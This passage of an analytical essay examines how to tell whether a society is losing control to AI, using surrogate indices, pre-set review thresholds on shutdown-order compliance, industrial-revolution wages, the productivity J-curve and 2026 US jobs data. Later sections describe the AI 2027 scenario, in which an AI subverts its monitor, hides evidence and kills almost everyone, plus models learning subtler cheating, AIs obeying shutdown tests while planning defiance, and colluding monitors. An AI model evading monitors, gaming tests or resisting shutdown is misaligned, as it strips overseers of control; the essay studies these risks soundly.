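The first problem would be comparing the new case with older ones. If companies and governments no longer need workers, high incomes may no longer predict that people will keep their influence, and could even be associated with losing it. The method also requires the older data to include cases like the new one, and no past country had both Plenty's income and ministries run by AI.

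Surrogacy is just as doubtful. AI could reduce people's freedom by making the ministries' systems impossible to shut down, without affecting income, health or satisfaction. The treatment would also continue after the early measurements, since AI systems would keep changing and gaining new powers. Sigerson and colleagues point out that even an ordinary permanent change to an online service breaks the classical assumption for this reason.

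An early measurement can also stop predicting later outcomes once somebody tries to improve it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone want the product. Similarly, an AI system trained to please its users could make them more satisfied without making them better off. In the worst case, the early measure rises while the later outcome falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the "surrogate paradox".

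Statisticians are working on some of these problems. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for instance, proposes a version of the surrogate index for cases in which something unmeasured affects both the early and late results. But no statistical correction can supply a second Plenty without AI to compare with the first. Without that comparison, a constant error of the kind that cancelled out in Riverside would bias the verdict on the whole society.

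The method is more promising for narrow questions. A health service could introduce an AI diagnostic system in randomly chosen hospitals and test each year how well doctors diagnose patients without it. Results from these first hospitals would show which early changes predict a loss of skill five years later. Officials could then use those early changes to judge hospitals that adopted the system later, and follow some of them for the full five years to check that the predictions still held. The experts in Sigerson's workshop stressed that even a few long experiments are very valuable, and that without any, nobody can tell whether a surrogate works.

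### Scheduled reviews with thresholds fixed in advance

Regular reviews let a judge respond early to strong evidence while collecting the data for a more certain verdict. But each review is another chance to mistake noise for a trend. With ten independent reviews, each with a 2% chance of wrongly finding a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. With a 16% chance at each, it is about 83%. The real figures would be lower, because reviews that share most of their data tend to make the same errors. The test with the 16% error rate would still give false alarms fairly often, so any response it triggers should take few resources and be easy to undo.

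Here is how a panel might monitor the specimen verdict's main indicator, the share of shutdown and retraining orders that take full effect within 30 days:

1. **Before collecting any data**, the panel publishes the smallest decline it wants to detect, its estimate of the noise, and the window that the formula then gives. It compares the end of that window with the earliest plausible point of no return, leaving time to respond. If the window is too long, the panel tests more often or looks for a better indicator.
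2. The panel fixes the starting date and the thresholds in advance. Otherwise, somebody could look at the chart, pick the year from which the line appears to rise or fall, and find a trend in almost any noisy series.
3. It holds a review every year, and an extra one whenever total research effort has doubled or an AI system is about to gain control of another essential service.
4. At each review it uses all the data since the start, and it runs old and new tests side by side whenever the method changes.
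5. It follows the responses that it has already published, unless it explains in public why it is departing from them.

| Result of a review | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of orders work, and there is no sign of a decline | Continue, but describe the result as "no decline detected" until the full window has passed |
| The estimated trend is at least one standard error below zero | Give AI systems no new powers over essential services until the next review |
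| The estimated trend is at least two standard errors below zero, or fewer than 95% of orders work | Investigate, and return some decisions to people while the investigation lasts |
| An AI system running food, power or the armed forces can't be shut down by any available means | Use emergency powers immediately, without waiting for a review |

The response in the last row doesn't require a trend, because a single failure of that kind may be close to irreversible. Six more years of data would only make people more certain that they had lost control. The other responses can wait for evidence because most of the harm they prevent would build up slowly. Each of these should expire after a year unless renewed at the next review, which limits the harm from a false alarm and makes it harder for a government to make a temporary restriction permanent.

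The panel will sometimes have good reasons to depart from its thresholds. Sigerson and colleagues think it appropriate for decision-makers to adjust a forecast when they know how the present case differs from earlier ones. A strike at the power company, for example, might delay some shutdown orders for a month without showing any loss of control. But a panel under pressure can easily find a special explanation for bad news, so it should record what it expects to happen if the explanation is right, and check at the next review whether that happened.

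## Telling a temporary setback from a lasting decline

A panel that has found a falling trend still doesn't know whether the fall will end. People who defend a painful change often say it will, because past technologies brought years of disappointment before large gains. Economists have closely studied two such cases: the slow growth of British wages during the industrial revolution, and the weak productivity growth that can follow a major invention.

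### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. His figures for growth per year show when the change came:

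| Period | Output per worker | Part of that growth due to more capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.11 points | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.13 points | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.37 points | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.30 points | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average real wages began to grow.

Allen uses one mechanism to explain why wages first lagged behind output and later rose with it. The new inventions made workers more productive, but only with machines, factories, and housing in the growing towns. Businesses could rarely use extra labour in place of this capital, so it became scarce and the return on it rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, while owners saved a fairly steady fraction of their income. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment,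 which rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

He fitted his model to the shares of national income that went to landlords, capitalists and workers in 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the change between those years. When he removed population growth from the simulation, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't have been the only cause.

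Other historians give more weight to particular events. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain raised the buying power of wages. Allen considers these events incidental, since his model works without them. In his account, the profits that came with the hardship also paid for the recovery, but if the other historians are right, it depended partly on the outcome of the political fight over the Corn Laws.

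Historians also dispute the size of the pause. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) lists several estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18% instead of 12%, while Humphries and Weisdorf estimate 35% and Clark 46.5%. Newer data put the growth of output per worker at about 38%, so on Clark's estimate wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even Clark's series contains a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates.

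Using Allen's wages with the newer output data, Crafts finds a smaller gap that closed sooner. By 1840, output per worker was 44% above its 1770 level and real wages were 27% above theirs. By 1850, the figures were 54% and 49%. Crafts also argues that much of the gap came from prices. Cloth and other British factory exports were getting cheaper, so the price of British output moved differently from the cost of living. Measured against the price of what the country produced, pay rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output. Workers' share of national income therefore hardly changed, and capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landlords. In his view, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Their largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850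 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

In Crafts's series the gap was widest in 1840. An observer that year could have known that wages had disappointed for decades. Well-known theories of the time would have supported a false alarm, since the economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus had argued that any rise in wages would speed up population growth, which would push wages back down to the minimum needed to live. The most useful evidence would have been the growth of capital per worker, which had sped up after 1830, but nobody had national accounts then, and economic historians reconstructed these figures only in the twentieth century. An observer could have watched the railways being built without knowing whether they amounted to enough investment to raise wages, or whether Parliament would repeal the Corn Laws, as it did in 1846.

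A recovery in the average can also hide a permanent loss for particular people. The weekly pay of Britain's handloom weavers rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830 as power looms replaced them. Their number fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 by 1850.

### The productivity J-curve

In other cases, part of the setback is an error in the statistics. A *general-purpose technology* is one with uses throughout the economy, such as steam power, computing or AI. To benefit from it, companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and national accounts measure these investments poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

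Suppose an insurance company has 100 employees who process 1,000 claims a week.

1. In the first year, it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around new software. The other 90 process 900 claims, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have also produced something. If the new procedures are worth as much as the claims they would have processed, true productivity hasn't changed.
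2. When the redesign is finished, all 100 go back to processing claims and manage 1,300 a week. Measured productivity is 44% above its low point. This overstates the improvement, partly because the low point was misleading and partly because statisticians don't count the new procedures as capital that helps to produce the 1,300.

On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

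Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In a 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. They found that the effects were large for software, smaller for hardware, and small but growing for AI.

These estimates leave much of the period's disappointing growth unexplained. If the gap widened from 11.3% to 15.9% in thirteen years, official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Most of the gap had opened by 2004, so the correction also raises estimated growth before then. Syverson (2022) reports in *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides on the same research, that labour productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year to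 1.2%.

A judge at the end of 2017 would have had more than a decade of weak official figures. An estimate of the hidden investment appeared the next year, but the size of that investment didn't show whether it would pay off. In the example, measured productivity would also fall by 10% if the new software were useless and the ten employees were wasting their time. A judge inside the company could compare the first redesigned office with the others. Without such evidence, anyone can blame any bad productivity figure on unmeasured investments.

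The J-curve also applies only to measured output, so it gives no reason to think a family that has lost its income is better off than it appears.

### Remembered recoveries and promised ones

Nobody in 1840 could have known that the British experience was a pause, because a decline can be recognized as a pause only after it ends. People mostly remember the societies that recovered, which makes recovery look more likely than it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 societies recover from a serious setback, and that historians write about 50 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Someone who reads all the histories will find a recovery rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%, when the true rate is 60%. Anyone using past cases to support optimism should therefore list the setbacks before finding out how each one ended.

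People who expect a recovery may also overlook the work that produced earlier ones. Britain repealed the Corn Laws after a long political campaign, and in 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile factories to ten hours. Historians disagree about how much such measures contributed. But if officials in 1840 had concluded that wages would recover by themselves, they would have had less reason to change anything.

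Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to utopian plans, saw a political danger in promises of future benefit. In his lecture *Utopia and Violence* he argued that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the happiness of later ones, which may never come. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he added that a government rebuilding society will inconvenience many people and will have to ignore some unreasonable complaints. In doing so it will also ignore reasonable complaints that could show its plan is failing. If the government has set no date for the promised benefit, it can respond to each bad year by asking for more time.

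But a rule against all hardship would block some routes to safety. In the lake dilemma, people can reach a lasting good state only by passing through a bad one. A country that refused any fall in current income could not even take workers out of production to train them. Popper still has a point, because a government can always claim to be on such a route. So people need a way to tell claims they can check from claims that nobody could ever prove wrong.

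### Four predictions to make in advance

Anyone who calls a hardship temporary should state four things before the outcome is known:

1. **Depth:** how bad conditions will get, and for whom.
2. **Duration:** the date by which they will have recovered.
3. **Cause:** what will produce the recovery, including any laws or spending it depends on.
4. **First sign:** which indicator will improve before the others, by how much and by when.

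If a predicted recovery doesn't happen on time, that doesn't prove the decline is permanent, since recovery might come later or from a different cause. But it should lower confidence in the explanation that predicted the recovery, and a new deadline should count as a new claim made after one failed prediction.

Two invented towns, Eastfield and Westfield, show why the first sign matters most. Both lose jobs when local factories install new machines. The table gives each town's average income, with year 1 set at 100, and the number of technicians who can run and repair the machines.

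| Year | Income, Eastfield | Income, Westfield | Technicians, Eastfield | Technicians, Westfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 94 | 94 | 225 | 185 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 260 | 165 |
| 4 | 88 | 88 | 305 | 140 |
| 5 | 92 | 85 | 350 | 115 |
| 6 | 98 | 81 | 390 | 90 |
| 7 | 105 | 76 | 420 | 70 |

Eastfield and Westfield have identical incomes for four years. Income falls by less each year (6 points, then 4, then 2), so a judge who watched only income might expect both towns to recover soon. Eastfield's income is low partly because some of its workers are in training. Westfield has no trainees, and nobody replaces the technicians who retire.

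Suppose that in year 2 both mayors say the hardship is temporary. Each predicts that the town's income will never fall below 85 and will be above 100 by year 7. Each also predicts that newly trained technicians will bring the recovery, and that the town will have at least 250 of them by year 3. Eastfield meets every prediction. Westfield has only 165 technicians in year 3, which casts doubt on its mayor's explanation three years before income falls below 85 in year 6.

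The count is useful only because these towns need technicians. If nobody wanted to buy the factories' products, Eastfield could train 420 technicians and stay poor. The judge chooses which stock to count based on a prediction about the cause, and if that prediction is wrong, a growing stock can give false reassurance. Someone judging Britain in 1840 would have counted capital per worker if they accepted Allen's explanation, or votes in Parliament if they blamed the Corn Laws.

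### American office jobs in late 2026

White-collar employment in the United States is a current example. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the workforce. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued along its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to companies not hiring people, rather than people losing their jobs. The report says AI may be a cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

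Other indicators look better. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

On a *transition account* of these figures, AI is moving people out of some jobs and will create others, so the trouble will pass. On a *decline account*, employers will need people less and less. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, predicts that AI will create more jobs in the end, but says it is hard to know which jobs, when or in what industries. She also worries about people who lose out along the way. Senator Bernie Sanders takes seriously the warnings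 that many millions of jobs could disappear over the next decade, but adds that nobody really knows. Neither view is specific enough to check.

All three headline figures fit either account. Output per hour should rise whether AI helps people do more or replaces them. The J-curve makes this figure even harder to interpret, because hidden investment in AI could make true productivity growth higher than 2.1%, while returns on earlier hidden investment could make it lower.

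Unemployment can stay low when fewer people are looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by about 1.04 million over the year. Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration. If many people were giving up looking for work, the number outside the labour force who say they want a job should rise, but it fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. This is some evidence against a lasting decline, although it is only one month's figure.

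The shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the trend chosen for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, instead extends the 2015 to 2019 growth trend in five office-based industries and finds about 3 million jobs missing. Levanon argues that a temporary gap should narrow as conditions settle, whereas this one has widened since late 2022. He also points out that the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, so excess hiring by tech companies can't be the main explanation.

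These are good reasons to take the decline account seriously, but a widening gap doesn't prove hardship. Levanon's trend grows by 1.9% a year, or about 700,000 jobs, so the gap would widen by that much each year even if office employment held steady. If a graduate became a nurse instead of an analyst, office employment would stay one job below the trend, but this needn't harm anyone. To judge whether people are worse off, we need to know what happens to those who would once have taken these jobs.

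The evidence about young workers is mixed. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by 16% since late 2022, according to a World Economic Forum and PwC report cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs*. But the University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million job postings that found no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. Entry-level jobs made up 12.6% of postings in 2025, more than in any of the previous eight years outside the post-pandemic boom. Postings don't show how many people companies hired, and a national average can rise while entry-level office jobs disappear.

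The two accounts make different predictions about what comes next:

| Indicator | Transition account | Decline account |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level share of postings where companies use AI widely | Returns to its earlier average | Keeps falling, and other industries follow |
| People who would once have started in offices | Find other work at similar pay | Take longer to find work and earn less |
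| Real hourly pay | Catches up with output per hour | Keeps falling behind |
| People out of work for at least 27 weeks (1.9 million in November) | Stays about level or falls | Rises, or more of them stop looking |
| Workers gaining professional experience | Recovers as companies redesign junior jobs | Shrinks year after year |

Pay is already lagging behind productivity. Real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% over the year in which output per hour rose by 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and labour's share of output is at a record low. The gap of about 1.1 percentage points is wider than the yearly gap in Allen's figures for 1800–1830, but Allen's gap lasted thirty years, and a single year of slow pay growth is fairly common. Crafts's point about prices also applies, because the compensation figure is adjusted for the prices of what consumers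 buy and the output figure for the prices of what businesses produce.

The last row of the table is the nearest equivalent to the technicians in Eastfield and Westfield. Junior staff learn by preparing documents and doing research, which AI now often does. A company that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 could do well for years with its existing staff and discover only in the 2030s that nobody was ready to replace its managers. If AI could do the managers' work by then, output might not suffer, but fewer people would be able to check the AI's decisions or resume making those decisions themselves.

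A supporter of the transition account could make a checkable claim by predicting, for example, that the shortfall on the 2005–19 path will never exceed 3 million and that real pay will be growing as fast as output per hour by 2030. They might expect the recovery to come from new businesses that AI makes profitable, and its first sign to be the entry-level share of postings in AI-heavy industries returning to its average by mid-2028. If the recovery depends on politics, the prediction should include the political steps it needs. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. A forecast that relies on his plan would fail if Congress never passed it, even if the economics were right.

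Those who see a lasting decline should also say which results would count against their view, such as two years in which young people's pay and employment improved while companies kept adopting AI.

Interest rates will complicate the comparison. Investors widely expect the Federal Reserve to raise them in December 2026, which would slow hiring regardless of AI's effects. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027 because of both higher rates and AI. His forecast is specific enough to check, but a slow half-year would be consistent with either a temporary setback or a lasting decline. Comparing industries that are equally sensitive to interest rates but use AI to different degrees would be more informative.

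The next monthly jobs report, due on 8 January 2027, won't settle the matter either. The government has just cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a revision larger than the gap between Tombs's forecast and the 2026 average of 70,000 a month.

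## When the indicators look good before a sudden failure

Britain's handloom weavers could see that their pay was falling, but a society can be heading for ruin while its welfare is high and still rising. Someone who checks the trend as well as the level will then be even more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Scenarios in which life improves after control is lost

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that hands more and more of its research to AI. In September 2027, its staff find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials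 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

| Date in the race ending | What people can see | What has happened to control |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Fast economic growth, friendlier politics, popular new apps | This is probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
| Mid-2028 | Soaring tax revenue, new medicines every week, generous support for people who lose their jobs | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice, and it has subverted the system that monitors it |
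| Late 2029 | Cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, peace between the United States and China | The AI system that both countries have adopted has no rival |
| Mid-2030 | The AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons | |

From about the start of 2028 this world is a "sunny abyss", where life is good but disaster is coming. For more than two years, anyone judging it by welfare would find a high level and an excellent trend. People grow more trusting with each quiet week, and they joke about the researchers who predicted disaster. Some measures of gradual disempowerment would get worse. For example, officials would override AI advice less often, but the override rate is ambiguous by itself.

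The forecasters have revised their dates several times. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by December 2025 they expected AI to code autonomously only in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

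The largest change came in November, after the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers entirely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI does far less on real work than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

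These revisions all concern speed. They don't test whether life would keep improving while people lost control, which is the part of the scenario that matters most for judging outcomes.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force might cut reported crime without preventing crime, or a company might raise its customers' reported satisfaction without improving their lives. At first the measure and the real goal improve together. Later only the measure improves, and by then people may be unable to take back the influence they have given away. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and cause a sudden breakdown. The whimper could come first, with years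 of good indicators before the collapse.

A disaster might also have no single cause. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls this a "hot mess" and guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, this is how it will happen. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that nobody had intended. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack of moderate size, and the government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a brief advantage and strikes first. Overall, Barak expects things to go well.

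Until the final strike, each of these events might look manageable to someone following a separate indicator for each risk. Suppose a country has six safeguards, such as its courts and a hotline to its main rival, and each fails in 10% of years. If they fail independently, four or more fail in the same year about 0.13% of the time. Suppose instead that one year in ten is a crisis in which each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and that failures are rare enough in other years to keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10%. Four or more then fail in about 3.4% of years, 27 times as often, although the record of any one safeguard would look the same in both cases.

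### A model of skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people could suddenly lose a skill after a long period in which little seemed wrong. The model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1: H, people's skill at some kind of work, and D, the share of that work they delegate to AI.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D<sub>avg</sub>

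In the first equation, people learn by practising, so they learn less when they delegate more. They also learn slowly if they have little skill to build on or little left to learn. The last term is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when the people around them delegate a lot (D<sub>avg</sub> is the average). The constants α, β, γ and δ set the strength of learning, forgetting, the response to better AI, and social pressure, respectively. The constant ε (0.01) lets people relearn a skill they have lost completely.

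While K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. A boundary separates the populations that will reach one state from those that will reach the other.

Present skill doesn't tell us which side of the boundary a population is on. Suppose two engineering firms use the same AI, with K at 0.85, and their staff start with the same skill, 0.80. One firm delegates 2% of its work and the other 10%. We can step the equations forward using the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5):

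| Step | Skill, first firm | Delegation, first firm | Skill, second firm | Delegation, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2% | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2% | 0.82 | 14% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 2% | 0.83 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2% | 0.80 | 59% |
| 30 | 0.94 | 2% | 0.62 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1% | 0.34 | 100% |

Skill in the second firm rises for eleven steps. Anyone who measured it at step 11 would find a high level and an unbroken upward trend, although the firm has been on the wrong side of the boundary from the start. The warning sign is that delegation has more than doubled.

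The boundary also moves as AI improves. It contains one balance point, where a population would stay if undisturbed. With the same constants, delegation at that point is 27% when K is 0.5, 9% when K is 0.85 and 3% when K is 0.95. A firm can therefore end up on the wrong side of the boundary because its AI supplier releases a better product, even if its staff have changed nothing.

Park and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 people, with random variation and occasional AI failures. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply. In the equations alone, the skilled state stays stable until K reaches 1. Skill drops earlier in the simulations because random variation pushes people across the boundary as it gets closer.

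AI reached this threshold years ago by the paper's own measure. Park and colleagues calculate K by dividing an AI system's test scores by those of human experts and averaging the results across general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its disputed bar exam result, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because exams can exaggerate what AI can do at work. If the threshold is real, people who delegate most of a job should already be losing the skill, although some skills fade so slowly that the loss could take years to show.

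Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. The main data are school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption standing in for delegation, so nearly the whole period came before capable AI. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 results with three parameters. A model of exponential decline explains 96.1% with 16 parameters, and separate straight lines explain 98.1% with 30, but the three-parameter model does better under a standard penalty for extra parameters. The larger problem is that the fit uses only the first equation and takes D from the data. The boundary comes from the feedback between the two equations, so even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the boundary exists.

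They also overstate how hard recovery would be. They write that people who had lost a skill completely would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to get back to 0.5, but solving their equation gives about 92. Without AI, the second firm's staff could recover from 0.34 to 0.80 in about 40 steps, compared with about 30 for the fall. In the model, dependence lasts mainly because people keep delegating as long as AI is better than they are.

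### Early-warning signals

A system close to this kind of boundary often recovers more slowly from small shocks. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*, and it could be a warning sign while the level and trend still look good.

Suppose that small random shocks hit an indicator every month, and that a share φ of each shock remains a month later. This φ is the month-to-month correlation in the trend-detection formula, usually called *autocorrelation*. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of the indicator is 1 ÷ (1 − φ<sup>2</sup>).

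| φ | Months until half of a shock has faded | Variance of the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |

Slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance therefore tend to appear together. A judge can look for the last two in ordinary data, without waiting for a large shock.

The signals have worked in experiments. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory bass to a lake in Michigan and reported in 2011 that warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised the same lake until the signals appeared, then stopped fertilising it, which reversed an algal bloom. Laboratory yeast populations also fluctuated more and recovered more slowly as researchers brought them closer to collapse.

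Early warning signals give false positives often enough to matter. Variance, for example, can rise just because the shocks get bigger. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013 that the same signals can also come before smooth changes. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. These often showed apparent warning signals too, so a researcher who studies only famous collapses will overrate the signals.

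The signals can also be absent before a real collapse. A large enough shock can push a system over the boundary before it has slowed down. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked in Greenland ice cores for the signals before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and didn't find them. A sudden jump in AI capability could be such a shock. On Park and colleagues' measure, K rose from 0.57 to 0.86 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nobody could have watched K approach 0.85 gradually.

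People can also miss the warning signs of a sudden failure by tracking the wrong variable. Near the skilled state in Park and colleagues' equations, a temporary burst of delegation takes about 3 steps to fade by half when K is 0.5, 9 steps when it is 0.85 and 28 steps when it is 0.95. But if staff lose some skill without delegating more, they regain it at the same speed whatever K is, so someone who tracked only those losses would see no slowing.

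It also takes many readings to estimate variance and autocorrelation reliably, and slowing makes ordinary trends harder to detect. If φ were 0.95 instead of 0, the inspectors who needed 6.5 years to find a decline in reviewers' performance would need about 22. A rise in variance and autocorrelation is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a rise is little reassurance.

### Indicators that somebody wants to look good

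Indicators can also look good because people have manipulated them. In Atlanta, school test scores rose for years, and in 2009 a national association named the city's superintendent the best in the country. Two years later, state investigators reported that educators at 44 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests, many by correcting pupils' answers. Both the level and the trend of the scores had looked good. The evidence of cheating was on the answer sheets, where an improbable number of wrong answers had been changed to right ones.

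An institution can produce a rising trend by cheating a little more each year. Suppose reviewers check an AI's work, and their managers measure the share of errors they catch by planting some. The true share falls by 2 points a year, but the managers' bonuses depend on the result, so they plant easier errors each year, which adds 3 points a year to the reported share. The reported share therefore rises by 1 point a year, and after a decade it overstates performance by 30 points. An independent test would expose a gap that large, but by then it might be too late to recover.

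An AI system that understood how people judged it could do the same without any official's help. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5, which designed much of the monitoring system, knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and ensures that none appears. It also arranges for the committee members to see whatever will increase their trust in it.

Training can hide bad behaviour even if no system plans to hide it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose monitors catch 90% of crude cheating but only 10% of subtle cheating. A model that cheats crudely 100 times and subtly 10 times is caught 91 times. After training, it cheats crudely 10 times and subtly 60 times, and is caught 15 times. Detected cheating has fallen by 84%, but actual cheating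 has fallen by only 36%.

A long record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an AI system has obeyed 100 test orders to shut down. A system with an ordinary fault that made it disobey 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of obeying all 100, so the record is good evidence against that fault. But a system that can recognise every test, and plans to disobey only when it matters, would obey them all. A judge who gave that possibility a 10% chance before the tests should still give it 10% afterwards. The tests would be evidence against it if such a system sometimes mistook a test for a real opportunity. If it did so in 5% of tests and disobeyed each time, a perfect record would cut the 10% to less than 0.1%.

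How much this matters depends on whether AI systems will scheme in this way. Barak thinks current models show "bounded" misalignment, meaning they may cut corners on a task or misread it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He therefore thinks people can use some AI systems to monitor others. Three independent monitors that each catch half of all violations would together catch about 88%. If the monitors colluded with the system they were watching, adding more wouldn't help. Barak can't rule out scheming in more capable models, but he expects to see warning signs first.

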